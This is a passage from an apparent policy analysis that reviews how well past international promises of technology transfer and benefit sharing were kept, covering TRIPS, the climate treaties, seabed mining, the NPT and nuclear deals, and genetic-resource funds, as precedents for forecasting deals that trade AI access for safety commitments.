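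Another South Centre paper, *Towards a Development-Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (Syam, 2026), is harsher. It calls implementation of Article 66.2 weak because many reports still list seminars, training courses and study visits instead of licensing, joint ventures or support for local production. Syam proposes counting the share of reported activities that involve such concrete transfers. That would repeat Moon's exercise with a stricter test and be a much better basis for a forecast than the number of programmes.

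Little is known about results partly because WTO members have chosen not to review them. Article 71.1 requires the TRIPS Council to review how members have implemented the agreement, and in 2000 the General Council decided that this review should address the effects on developing countries' trade and development. The review has never taken place. Members disagree about its scope, and each side prefers a review that would mostly examine the other's performance. Syam reports that developing countries want it to cover technology transfer and public health, while the EU, the United States, Japan and others want members to compare their domestic laws and practices.

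Members discussed the G-90 list again at the Council's April 2026 meeting, according to a Shanghai university's copy of a WTO note (SUFE, *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints*, 2026). The LDCs were still dissatisfied later in the year. Third World Network, an advocacy group, reports that Nepal, speaking for them at the UN's intellectual property agency, called for "effective operationalization" of the TRIPS provisions for LDCs, particularly Article 66.2.

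The most recent annual review took place on 12 and 13 November 2026. WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026) mentions workshops on intellectual property, cybersecurity, digital health records and fish farming among the programmes members highlighted. The secretariat also presented a new tool for searching and filtering the reports. The tool should make a count like Moon's much quicker, but any results that governments never recorded will still be missing.

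LDCs have little prospect of enforcing the article. None had brought a formal complaint by 2008, when Moon judged that the vague wording made the outcome of any case unpredictable. Another route may have opened on 30 March 2026, when a long-standing ban on "non-violation" complaints under TRIPS lapsed. In these complaints, a country argues that it lost a benefit it could reasonably expect, even though nobody broke a rule. An LDC could in principle argue that technology was such a benefit. But developing countries generally wanted to keep the ban because they feared complaints against their own public-health measures, and members disagree about the legal position now that the ban has lapsed. An LDC is unlikely to be the first to test that position.

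### Climate: more detail and some money

Moon pointed to the 1992 UN climate convention as a more comprehensive text that WTO members could learn from. An annex lists the countries that must help, essentially the OECD's members at the time. Article 4.5 requires them to finance technology transfer as well as encourage it, so there is funding that a forecaster can count.

The article still leaves providers considerable discretion. "All practicable steps" lets a government argue that forcing a patent owner to share is impracticable. "As appropriate" leaves open how much it must pay. Because the duty covers "the transfer of, or access to" technology, an ordinary sale may satisfy it. A Kenyan utility that buys German wind turbines at full price has gained access to them, even if nobody in Kenya learns how to build one.

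Under Article 4.7 of the UN climate convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties of their commitments" on finance and technology. This resembles a bargain that trades access for cooperation, but the convention gives no institution the power to rule that providers have failed or to say which duties recipients may then drop. Developing countries also had few specific duties in 1992 that they could have refused to carry out. The clause has given them an argument to use in negotiations, but no effective way to penalize providers.

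The 2015 Paris Agreement is no firmer. Its duty to "strengthen cooperative action" falls on every party, rich or poor, with no set amount or deadline. Article 10.6 adds that support, including financial support, "shall be provided" to developing countries for this work, but it does not name a provider, so if the support never came, it would be hard to say which government had broken the rule.

The climate treaties have produced institutions, which are easier to judge than the treaties' wording. One is the technology needs assessment, in which a developing country's government chooses priority sectors, ranks the technologies that would help most, identifies obstacles such as import duties or a shortage of technicians, and writes an action plan. In 2008 the Global Environment Facility, a fund that serves the convention, started a $50 million technology transfer programme that paid for assessments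 and pilot projects. Dozens of countries have since completed assessments.

Technology needs assessments fill a gap in the trade regime, where providers mostly described what they were already doing and recipients seldom specified what they wanted. But an assessment is only a request, so completing one doesn't show that any technology was transferred. It is more useful to know how many of the projects in the action plans found funding and went ahead, though the records on that are much patchier.

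Governments next agreed, in 2010, to create the Climate Technology Centre and Network, which began taking requests a few years later. A country submits a request through its designated office, and the centre arranges for experts to carry out a study, draft a regulation, train staff or plan a pilot project, but it does not buy power stations or patents. It can generally spend up to $250,000 on each request.

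The centre has taken on several hundred requests, so it clearly delivers something, but its scale is modest. In its first decade its budget was roughly $10 million a year, mostly from voluntary contributions. If it had spent all of that on requests of the maximum size, it could have met 40 a year for the whole developing world. Its annual budget was about one ten-thousandth of the $100 billion annual goal for climate finance. Even if the centre had answered every request, that would be very weak evidence of whether rich countries had taken "all practicable steps".

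The Clean Development Mechanism, which the 1997 Kyoto Protocol created for a different purpose, provides better evidence about actual technology. It let developers of emission-cutting projects in developing countries sell credits to richer countries. It did not require technology transfer, but many developers described the equipment and training they planned to bring in from abroad.

Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière (2008), in *The Clean Development Mechanism and the international diffusion of technologies*, examined 644 registered projects and found technology transfer in 43% of them. Those projects accounted for 84% of the emission cuts developers expected, because larger projects were more likely to involve foreign technology. Seres, Haites and Murphy (2009), in *Analysis of technology transfer in CDM projects*, examined 3,296 registered and proposed projects. Developers claimed transfer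 in about 36% of them, and these accounted for 59% of the expected cuts.

Whether "most" of the mechanism delivered technology therefore depends on the unit, since the answer is no when counting projects and yes when counting emissions. For AI, the equivalent choice might be between counting training programmes held and counting people trained.

Both studies relied on project documents in which developers described their own plans, and a plan to import a machine does not show that it arrived or that local engineers learned to maintain it. A low share could also be good news, because if Indian firms have learned to build a particular kind of boiler, the next Indian project does not need to import one. The figures are higher than Moon's 22%, but they are not directly comparable because Moon checked whether governments' programmes fitted a legal duty, whereas these studies looked for foreign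 technology in commercial projects.

The best-documented shortfall in the climate case is therefore the small budget that rich countries gave the main institution for technical advice, although they did set up the institutions they had agreed to. They never agreed on how much technology to transfer, so their transfers can't be checked against a target. Researchers also can't measure with much confidence how much clean technology spread because of the treaties, since falling prices and ordinary trade would have spread much of it anyway.

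### The deep seabed: a strong rule that never applied

The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 declared the minerals of the international seabed "the common heritage of mankind" and created an International Seabed Authority to license mining. The Authority was also to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, which would work for the benefit of all countries. A private or state contractor that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two operations, and the Authority would reserve half for the Enterprise or developing countries.

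A reserved site is not much use to someone without the equipment to mine it, which is where Annex III, Article 5 came in. Every mining contract had to include a promise by the contractor "to make available to the Enterprise on fair and reasonable commercial terms" the technology that it used. The rule worked in several steps:

1. The Enterprise would first look for equivalent technology on the open market.
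2. If it could not find any on reasonable terms, the Authority could require the contractor to license its own.
3. If another firm owned the technology, and the open market did not generally offer it, the contractor had to get that firm's written assurance that it would license the technology too. Without the assurance, the contractor could not use the technology in the international seabed at all.
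4. If the two sides could not agree on terms, either could take the dispute to binding arbitration.

Developing countries that applied to mine a reserved site could claim similar rights. The duty was to end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

The rule solved the problem that TRIPS and the climate convention left open. It bound the firm itself, through a contract that the firm needed in order to mine, so governments did not have to persuade firms to provide their technology. The Enterprise would still have to pay for it.

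That was also why industrialised countries disliked it. In January 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would not accept a convention with provisions for "the mandatory transfer of private technology", and that April the country voted against the final text. Other countries with mining firms, including Britain and West Germany, declined to sign. The technology rule was not the only reason, as they also had other objections, such as to limits on production and the cost of the Enterprise.

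By November 1993 the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force a year later. Nearly all came from developing countries, which were about to gain a legally binding claim to technology whose owners were mostly based in countries that had not joined the treaty. The International Seabed Authority would also have lacked the members best able to fund it.

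The UN had been holding talks since 1990 to avoid this outcome, and on 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a new agreement on seabed mining by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The last sentence of its section on technology cancels the old rule: "The provisions of Annex III, article 5, of the Convention shall not apply." Instead, the Enterprise and developing countries must look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the Authority may ask contractors and their sponsoring governments to cooperate in helping them acquire it, though a contractor can cooperate without agreeing to license anything. Any such help must be on commercial terms and protect intellectual property.

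The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, less than four months later. Germany joined that autumn, and Japan, France and Britain followed over the next three years. The United States signed the new agreement but did not ratify it. Given their options, developing countries were probably sensible to trade a strong claim against countries that had stayed out for a weak one against countries that joined.

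A more modest duty, in Article 15 of the same annex, survived. It requires contractors to draw up practical training programmes for staff of the Authority and of developing countries, and contractors have since run such programmes. Training costs a mining company little and does not help a competitor much, and an outside observer can count the trainees.

The seabed case is awkward to include in a base rate. No contractor ever transferred technology under Annex III, Article 5, so a 1982 forecast that one would do so by 2000 would have been wrong. But no party broke the rule, because the states concerned had agreed to remove it before it could bind anyone. It makes sense to record the case as non-delivery, since a developing country that had planned in 1982 to mine with licensed equipment would not have received it. A separate note can record that the recipients consented to the change.

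Nobody knows how the rule would have worked, because commercial seabed mining had not started by 1994. Low metal prices and high costs had held it back, so the Enterprise had no immediate use for the technology. Firms might have complied once mining became profitable, or they might have kept their best equipment away from the international seabed. The record shows only that the owners' governments were unwilling to join on those terms. For a similar AI treaty, a forecaster should therefore estimate both the probability that the states where the leading companies are based will join with the clause intact and the probability that the companies will comply if those states do join.

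## Promises of peaceful technology in return for giving up weapons

Developing countries that wanted seabed-mining equipment had little to withhold if it never came. A country that gives up weapons and admits inspectors has more leverage because it can, in theory, reverse both decisions. Arms-control treaties are therefore the closest precedents for trading AI access for safety commitments. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" was inspired by the largest, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) also borrows from the NPT, proposing that only countries with certified AI regulation be allowed to import the most advanced chips.

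### A precise duty in exchange for a vague one

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the accounts and inspections used to check whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, applies the safeguards. In return, these members receive promises of peaceful nuclear technology in Articles IV and V. Article VI adds a promise to negotiate on disarmament.

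Article IV protects every member's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as the member does not seek weapons. Protecting this right requires nothing from providers, but the article also promises help. According to the UN disarmament office (UNODA)'s copy of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, all parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those "in a position to do so" must also help other countries develop nuclear energy, with consideration for poorer regions. The article gives no amount or date, and each government judges for itself whether it is in a position to help.

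The recipients' duty is much more exact. The original members had to start negotiating a safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to have it in force within 18 months of starting. Inspectors then visit their nuclear sites, but nobody inspects how much help the providers give. The treaty doesn't let a recipient suspend inspections because help has not arrived. To end its obligations formally, a recipient must withdraw on three months' notice after deciding that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and a cancelled training course is very unlikely to qualify.

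### What the IAEA delivered

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the main channel for the help that Article IV promises. It trains staff, sends experts and supplies equipment for purposes such as treating cancer and controlling insect pests. In 2024 it supported 151 countries and territories, including 36 least developed countries, according to the IAEA. Most of the work was in health, nutrition and farming rather than nuclear power.

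Most of the money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund. Members agree on a yearly target, and each has a share to pay, but contributions are voluntary. The figures below are from the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025).

| Year | Target (€ million) | Pledged (€ million) | Paid (€ million) | Paid as share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 65.6 | 94.1% |
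| 2016 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 93.5% |
| 2017 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 98.7% |
| 2018 | 85.7 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 92.6% |
| 2019 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 95.4% |
| 2020 | 88.1 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 92.4% |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 86.4 | 85.5 | 95.5% |
| 2022 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 97.7% |
| 2023 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 97.5% |
| 2024 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 95.0% |

Over the ten years, members paid €828 million of their €869 million target, or 95%. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) raised the next target to €98 million. Members had paid 99.6% of it by the end of 2025, according to the G-77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries.

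This is a very good record, but the members who pay also set the target, and they can choose one they expect to meet. The target rose by 14% between 2016 and 2024, while consumer prices in the euro area rose by about a quarter. The sums are also small. Even with donations from outside the Fund, the programme had €135 million in 2024, or about €900,000 for each country or territory it supported.

The success rate also depends on whether a forecaster counts the money paid or the governments that paid in full. In 2024, 111 of 177 member states (63%) paid their full share of the Fund's target, 16 paid part of it, and 50 paid nothing. Most of those 50 owed very little (Burundi's share was €960), but Spain owed almost €2 million, about 40% of the shortfall. The United States and China together owed nearly 40% of the target, and each paid 98.6% of its share. The Fund's income therefore depends mostly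 on whether a few large governments pay.

That is a reason for caution about 2026. In June the EU expressed deep concern, in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. In October Stricker's *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (2026) reported that the United States was limiting money for two leading nonproliferation agencies. Ten steady years are little guide to what happens when the largest contributor changes its policy.

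Recipients have other complaints. The G-77 noted that the programme's total new resources fell in 2025 even though members almost met the target, and that its funding was still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". It also objected to delayed or refused equipment and to visa restrictions on trainees and experts. A donor can pay its full share to the Fund and still refuse an export licence for equipment the Fund planned to buy.

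The programme also probably doesn't reward countries for giving up weapons. The IAEA was helping its members more than a decade before the NPT took effect. Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, belong to the IAEA and have received technical cooperation. The G-77 opposes attaching any conditions to the programme, which is understandable for countries that need the help, but this opposition makes the programme more like ordinary aid than one side of a bargain.

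### Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes

Article V, which looks strange today, covers the peaceful use of nuclear explosives. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use them to dig canals and harbours, release natural gas and create underground storage. A country that gave up nuclear weapons would also have to give up these explosives, because they could be used as weapons. Members therefore promised that such countries would get the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without discrimination. The charge for the explosives was to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs.

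Article V's wording is stronger than Article IV's. It covers price, calls for an international body to provide peaceful nuclear explosions, and says that negotiations "shall commence as soon as possible". The IAEA held expert meetings and studied procedures in the 1970s, but governments never concluded the special agreement that the article called for, and no country received an explosion under Article V.

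Peaceful nuclear explosions had failed as a technology before they were banned. In 1969, American and Australian officials considered using them to blast a harbour at Cape Keraudren in Western Australia, but dropped the idea within months. The United States ended its programme in the 1970s after 27 tests, having found that radioactive gas was hard to sell and that conventional digging was often cheaper. The Soviet Union carried out more than 120 peaceful explosions before it stopped in 1988. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests also covers peaceful explosions, and in 2000 NPT members agreed to interpret Article V in light of that ban.

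A forecaster should record Article V as undelivered. Hardly anyone was cheated, though, because recipients no longer wanted the promised technology by the time the providers might have had to supply it. Any pledge that names a specific technology runs the risk that recipients will stop wanting it, and the risk grows the longer the pledge lasts.

### Fuel for Tarapur

India never joined the NPT, so its claim to American nuclear fuel came from a bilateral agreement signed in 1963. The United States promised to supply enriched uranium for 30 years to two reactors of about 200 megawatts each at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. India promised to use only American fuel in them and to accept safeguards at the site. An American company built the station, which began commercial operation in 1969.

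On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device that it called a peaceful explosive. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, not from Tarapur. Congress responded four years later with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied (Miller 2017, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*). India refused because the safeguards would have opened its weapons work to inspectors.

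The law allowed existing customers a grace period of about two years, and the dispute peaked in 1980 over roughly 38 tons of fuel. In May, the commission that licenses American nuclear exports voted unanimously against the shipments. President Carter overruled it in June. The House of Representatives then voted 298 to 98 to block the sale, but the Senate backed Carter 48 to 46, and blocking it required both chambers. The United States shipped part of the fuel and held back the rest.

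In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over as supplier, which it did until the agreement expired in 1993. China and Russia later sold fuel for the station. India kept the reactors running throughout.

India considered the 1978 law a breach of contract, because it had accepted safeguards at Tarapur and the United States was adding a condition 15 years after signing. The United States answered that India had used heavy water supplied for peaceful purposes to make a bomb, and that Congress could not ignore this. India has the better case on the terms of the Tarapur agreement, but understandably, few members of Congress wanted to keep fuelling the reactors of a country that had recently tested a nuclear device.

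The officials who signed in 1963 probably meant to keep their word, but their successors worked under a different law. Even a small yearly risk of such a change becomes large over 30 years. With an invented figure of 3% a year, a pledge has only about a 40% chance (0.97³⁰) of lasting the whole period. A forecaster who judges a long pledge by the sincerity of the people signing it will therefore usually be too optimistic.

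The result also depends on whether the question names the provider. A question about whether the United States would supply Tarapur's fuel until 1993 would have resolved as no, but one about whether Tarapur would have fuel until then would have resolved as yes, because India found another seller.

### Reactors and oil for North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. Miller recounts that the Soviet Union agreed that year to help it build a nuclear power reactor, but construction never began. By 1992 the IAEA's analysis suggested that North Korea probably had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, after a crisis that brought them close to war.

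North Korea would freeze its existing reactors and its plant for extracting plutonium, and later dismantle them. In exchange, the United States would organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors, a type less convenient for making bomb material, and would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil until the first reactor was ready. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the reactors' estimated $4.6 billion cost.

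| What was promised | Who had to do it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two reactors of about 2,000 megawatts in total, with a target date of 2003 | US-led consortium | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 and finished neither reactor |
| 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year, after smaller first deliveries | US-led consortium | About 3.5 million tons arrived, often late, before deliveries stopped at the end of 2002 |
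| Fewer barriers to trade, and movement toward normal relations | Both, but mainly the United States | Washington eased some sanctions in 2000; the countries never exchanged ambassadors |
| A freeze on plutonium production, under IAEA monitoring | North Korea | The freeze lasted until December 2002 |
| Steps to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned uranium enrichment | North Korea | North Korea secretly sought enrichment equipment |

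The deal collapsed in late 2002. In October the American envoy James Kelly confronted North Korean officials with evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. In November the consortium suspended oil deliveries. In December North Korea announced that it would restart its old reactor, removed the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, and in February it restarted the reactor. The consortium suspended work on the two new reactors later that year and cancelled them in 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

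In the American account, North Korea broke the deal first. Its officials were buying enrichment equipment in the 1990s, with help from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, while American oil was still arriving. According to Kelly's delegation, North Korean officials admitted to the programme when he confronted them. On this view, the consortium was right to stop paying because North Korea had opened a second route to the bomb after freezing the first.

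North Korea denied making that admission and said the United States had defaulted first. The reactors were years behind schedule long before Kelly's visit, and nobody could have finished them by 2003. Congress had funded the oil slowly and reluctantly. Most sanctions stayed in place for more than five years, although the two sides had promised to start reducing barriers within three months. North Korea also said it never received the formal assurance against nuclear attack that the framework had promised, and in January 2002 President Bush named it as part of an "axis of evil".

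Both accounts contain a good deal of truth. The American side fell behind first, with delays on trade and the reactors visible by the mid-1990s. But 2003 was only a target date for the reactors, and some of the delay followed North Korea's own actions, such as sending a submarine into South Korean waters in 1996. North Korea's secret enrichment was also a more serious breach than late construction. In 2010 it showed American visitors an enrichment plant, which confirmed that it wanted the technology but left unclear how far it had got by 2002.

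The oil largely came, the reactors did not, and the freeze on plutonium held for eight years. A single yes-or-no answer would hide most of this history, so it makes sense to write a separate question for each item and to expect the cheap, divisible ones to be honored more often. A tanker of oil takes weeks to deliver, but a reactor takes a decade, during which elections and incidents can lead either side to lose interest.

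The order of events is clearer in the later bargain of 2015, when Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept close monitoring in exchange for relief from sanctions. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept complying at first, and Iran reduced its compliance only as the sanctions tightened. Verification made it clear who had left the deal, but it did not keep the United States in it.

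### Suppliers' clubs and the exemption for India

The NPT forbids members to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states unless safeguards cover what they export. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters decided this rule was too weak and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on what to sell and under what conditions. The group's guidelines are not a treaty, and most countries that buy nuclear technology had no part in writing them.

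The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules both strengthen and weaken the NPT's bargain. In 1992 the group adopted the American condition that a customer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. NPT members without nuclear weapons had already accepted this, so the rule mainly shut out India, Pakistan and Israel. It made NPT membership more valuable, because only members could buy freely.

But the exporters also restrict enrichment and reprocessing, which can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Even members that comply with the treaty may be unable to buy what Article IV seems to offer. In the 1970s the United States tried to stop or tighten proposed sales of this technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and according to Miller it succeeded at least partly in every case. Iran and South Korea were NPT members. Suppliers can reply that the right in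 Article IV is subject to the ban on weapons, and that "fullest possible" allows them to judge what is possible. That is a reasonable reading of a badly drafted promise, but it lets the provider decide how much the recipient benefits.

In September 2008 the group exempted India from the 1992 rule at the United States' request. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its voluntary pause in testing. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. Companies from Russia, France, Canada and elsewhere could then sell it fuel or reactors.

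Supporters of the exemption argued, with some justification, that India was never going to disarm and that safeguards on 14 of its 22 reactors were better than safeguards on a few. But the exemption made the trade look worse for countries that had given up weapons. South Africa had dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, partly to end its isolation, while India kept its arsenal and later got access to the same market. China then went ahead with more reactors for Pakistan, claiming that an older contract covered them. No member has left the NPT over this, so the damage may be smaller than critics feared. A government deciding whether to join a new bargain would still be wise to consider what holdouts might get later.

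Suppliers may not have seen civilian nuclear help mainly as a reward for restraint. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found strong support for his argument that governments offer help for strategic reasons, such as strengthening allies, and very little for the idea that concern about proliferation guides them. If he is right, a recipient's alliances predict whether help will come better than its record of compliance does.

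The treaties on biological and chemical weapons contain similar promises. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, both call for the "fullest possible exchange" of materials, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, but neither sets an amount. The chemical treaty has an organisation with 193 member states, inspectors and a budget, which, as Wasil and colleagues note, supports members' peaceful uses of chemistry. It trains chemists and helps equip laboratories, so a forecaster can measure some of the help it provides. The biological treaty has no inspectors and only a tiny support office, and it relies on states to share information voluntarily. Its members agreed to work on a mechanism for cooperation only in 2022, nearly half a century after the promise took effect. Exporters of chemical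 and biological equipment also coordinate their controls through the Australia Group, and developing countries make the same complaint about it as they do about the nuclear suppliers.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Providers hesitate to deliver if they think that their help will arm the recipient. Researchers have tested this fear with statistics, and they disagree.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compared countries' weapons programmes with the civilian nuclear agreements they had signed. He found that even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, made countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. He suggests that trained physicists and a working reactor make a bomb cheaper to build, so leaders are more tempted to build one when a threat appears.

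*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow 2014) examines the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear help, which earlier studies had overlooked. It found that countries receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the production and handling of reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. The result is uncomfortable because this is the main programme under Article IV. But most of the programme's work concerns health and farming, and the finding gives no reason to withhold that kind of help, such as radiotherapy machines.

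Both studies face the objection that cause and effect may run the other way. A government that secretly wants a bomb has reason to ask for reactors and training, so its ambition could have led to the help. Another weakness of Fuhrmann's measure is that it counts agreements whether or not the help was delivered. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power reactor during the period Fuhrmann studied. *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains replies to Fuhrmann's article. Kroenig's research found a link between the spread of weapons and a narrower kind of help, namely enrichment or reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

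Miller examined power reactors instead of agreements. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. Pursuit meant an important step, such as a cabinet decision to build a bomb.

| Country's situation | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year |
|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
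| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

When reactors under construction are counted, nuclear energy is associated with a risk more than twice as high. But the 0.51% comes from only about four cases, including Iran, which had stopped work on its reactor when it began its weapons programme. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes it easier to build a bomb with or without civilian help. Miller ran nine statistical models, most of which adjusted for such differences. Nuclear energy was associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons in seven of them, but the effect was not clearly different from zero in any of the nine.

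He also checked whether countries that already wanted a bomb were more likely to get one if they had a nuclear energy programme. Four of nine succeeded with a programme and three of eight without. Counting North Korea as having a programme, because of the unfinished reactors from the Agreed Framework, would change the result to five of ten against two of seven. There are too few cases for either comparison to support a firm conclusion.

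Miller found that 28 countries had a civilian power programme between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a bomb, which counts against the fear that such programmes usually lead to weapons programmes. This does not directly refute Fuhrmann, because Miller deliberately left out research reactors and general training. Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civilian cooperation may often hold back developing countries' capacity to make weapons, for example when training helps a country's best physicists find jobs abroad.

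Miller's most useful argument is that reactors might restrain a government because they attract the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, which makes a weapons programme harder to hide, and because they usually depend on imported fuel, which makes sanctions hurt more. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This dependence gives suppliers real power as long as they act together. They did not do so over Tarapur, and India kept both its reactors and its weapons programme.

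## Promises to share benefits from genes, pathogens and vaccines

Nuclear suppliers had leverage because recipient countries depended on them. With plants, microbes and viruses, that dependence is partly reversed, because companies in rich countries need biological material that poorer countries control. Under agreements on such material, a source country gives access to seeds, virus samples or genetic data, and the user promises money, products or technology in return. How fully users have kept these promises has depended a good deal on whether they still needed something from the source country when the benefits were due.

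### Genes and seeds

Before the 1990s, a company could usually take a plant from another country and develop a drug from it without owing that country anything. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, recognised that states have sovereign rights over their genetic resources. Anyone who wants to use these resources must now get the source country's informed consent and agree on terms, which may include royalties, joint research or training.

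The Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary treaty in force since 2014, requires its members to take steps to ensure that researchers and companies on their territory obtained foreign genetic material legally. The source country's permit, once registered internationally, serves as proof. The United States, home to many of the largest users of such material, has joined neither the protocol nor the treaty it supplements.

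Nobody knows how much these contracts have paid in total, because many are confidential. In one well-documented case from 2005, Ethiopia gave a Dutch company access to varieties of teff, a local grain, in return for a share of the profits and joint research. By the time the company went bankrupt in 2009, Ethiopia had received only about €4,000. A promise to share profits is worth little if the company that made it never earns any, or if the profits go to another company.

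Negotiating separately with each country is impractical for plant breeders, who may cross varieties from a dozen places. The plant treaty, in force since 2004, therefore pools 64 food and fodder crops. Anyone who takes seed from the pool signs a standard contract. A breeder who uses the seed to develop a new variety and stops others from breeding with that variety must pay 0.77% of the variety's sales to a Benefit-sharing Fund. Payment is voluntary if others remain free to breed with it.

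In 2009 the treaty's members set a target of $116 million for the Fund by the end of 2014. The Fund received well under a quarter of that, nearly all of it from governments. The first payment from a user's sales came only in 2018, when a Dutch vegetable-seed company paid about $119,000, or 0.1% of the target.

Few users broke their contracts. Breeding a new variety can take ten years, and many breeders owe nothing because they use a form of legal protection that leaves others free to breed with the result. Breeders can also work from their own seed collections. The treaty's members had set an income target without creating a duty likely to meet it.

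### The Cali Fund

Source countries have even less leverage over digital sequence information, which is genetic code stored as data. Public databases offer it free to anyone, so a company can use a Brazilian microbe's genes without asking Brazil for a sample. In 2024, members of the biodiversity convention created the Cali Fund and asked companies that profit from such data to pay it 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. For a company with $1.5 billion in profit and $10 billion in revenue, that would be $15 million or $10 million.

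A preparatory document mentioned that the Fund might raise $1 billion a year. The Fund opened in February 2025, and by October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Three small companies had paid, and two others had pledged a further $3,571. At $1 billion a year, the Fund would have collected about $1.7 billion by then, so it received roughly $4 for every $1 million it might have raised.

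The $1 billion was an estimate, and no company had promised to pay it. Contributions are voluntary, and an adviser at one environmental group said that no country had passed or was discussing a law to encourage them. Companies want safeguards on how the Fund spends the money, and they want national authorities to accept its certificates so that they do not pay twice. The drug industry's international federation argues that the scheme overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how firms use the data.

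Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told the news agency AFP that the small sum alone cannot show whether the Fund has failed. Twenty months is early, because the plant treaty received its first payment from sales only after 14 years. But the main obstacle will not shrink with time, because a company gets the same data whether or not it pays, and paying puts it at a disadvantage against rivals that don't.

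Governments discussed the Fund again at their October 2026 conference in Armenia. The president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirmed the two rates and invited ideas for other ways to charge, but it would not oblige companies to pay. It also proposed a working group, "subject to the availability of resources", to report to the following conference.

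A government that lets a foreign AI company copy its hospital records in return for access to future models would have a similar problem, because it could not take the copy back.

### Contracts for influenza viruses

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might be unable to afford. After four years of negotiation, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in 2011.

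The framework is not a treaty, but it relies on binding contracts. As *Navigating the policy landscape* explains, one standard agreement covers transfers between laboratories in WHO's influenza network, and another covers transfers to anyone outside it. The exchange works as follows:

1. A national laboratory finds an influenza virus that could cause a pandemic and sends a sample to the network.
2. The network's laboratories study the virus and may prepare a version suitable for making vaccine.
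3. A company that wants the material signs a contract with WHO.
4. If it makes vaccines or antiviral drugs, it chooses at least two commitments from a list of six. A vaccine maker can, for example, donate at least 10% of its output during a pandemic, reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.
5. If a pandemic begins, WHO receives its share as the factories produce it and distributes it according to risk and need.

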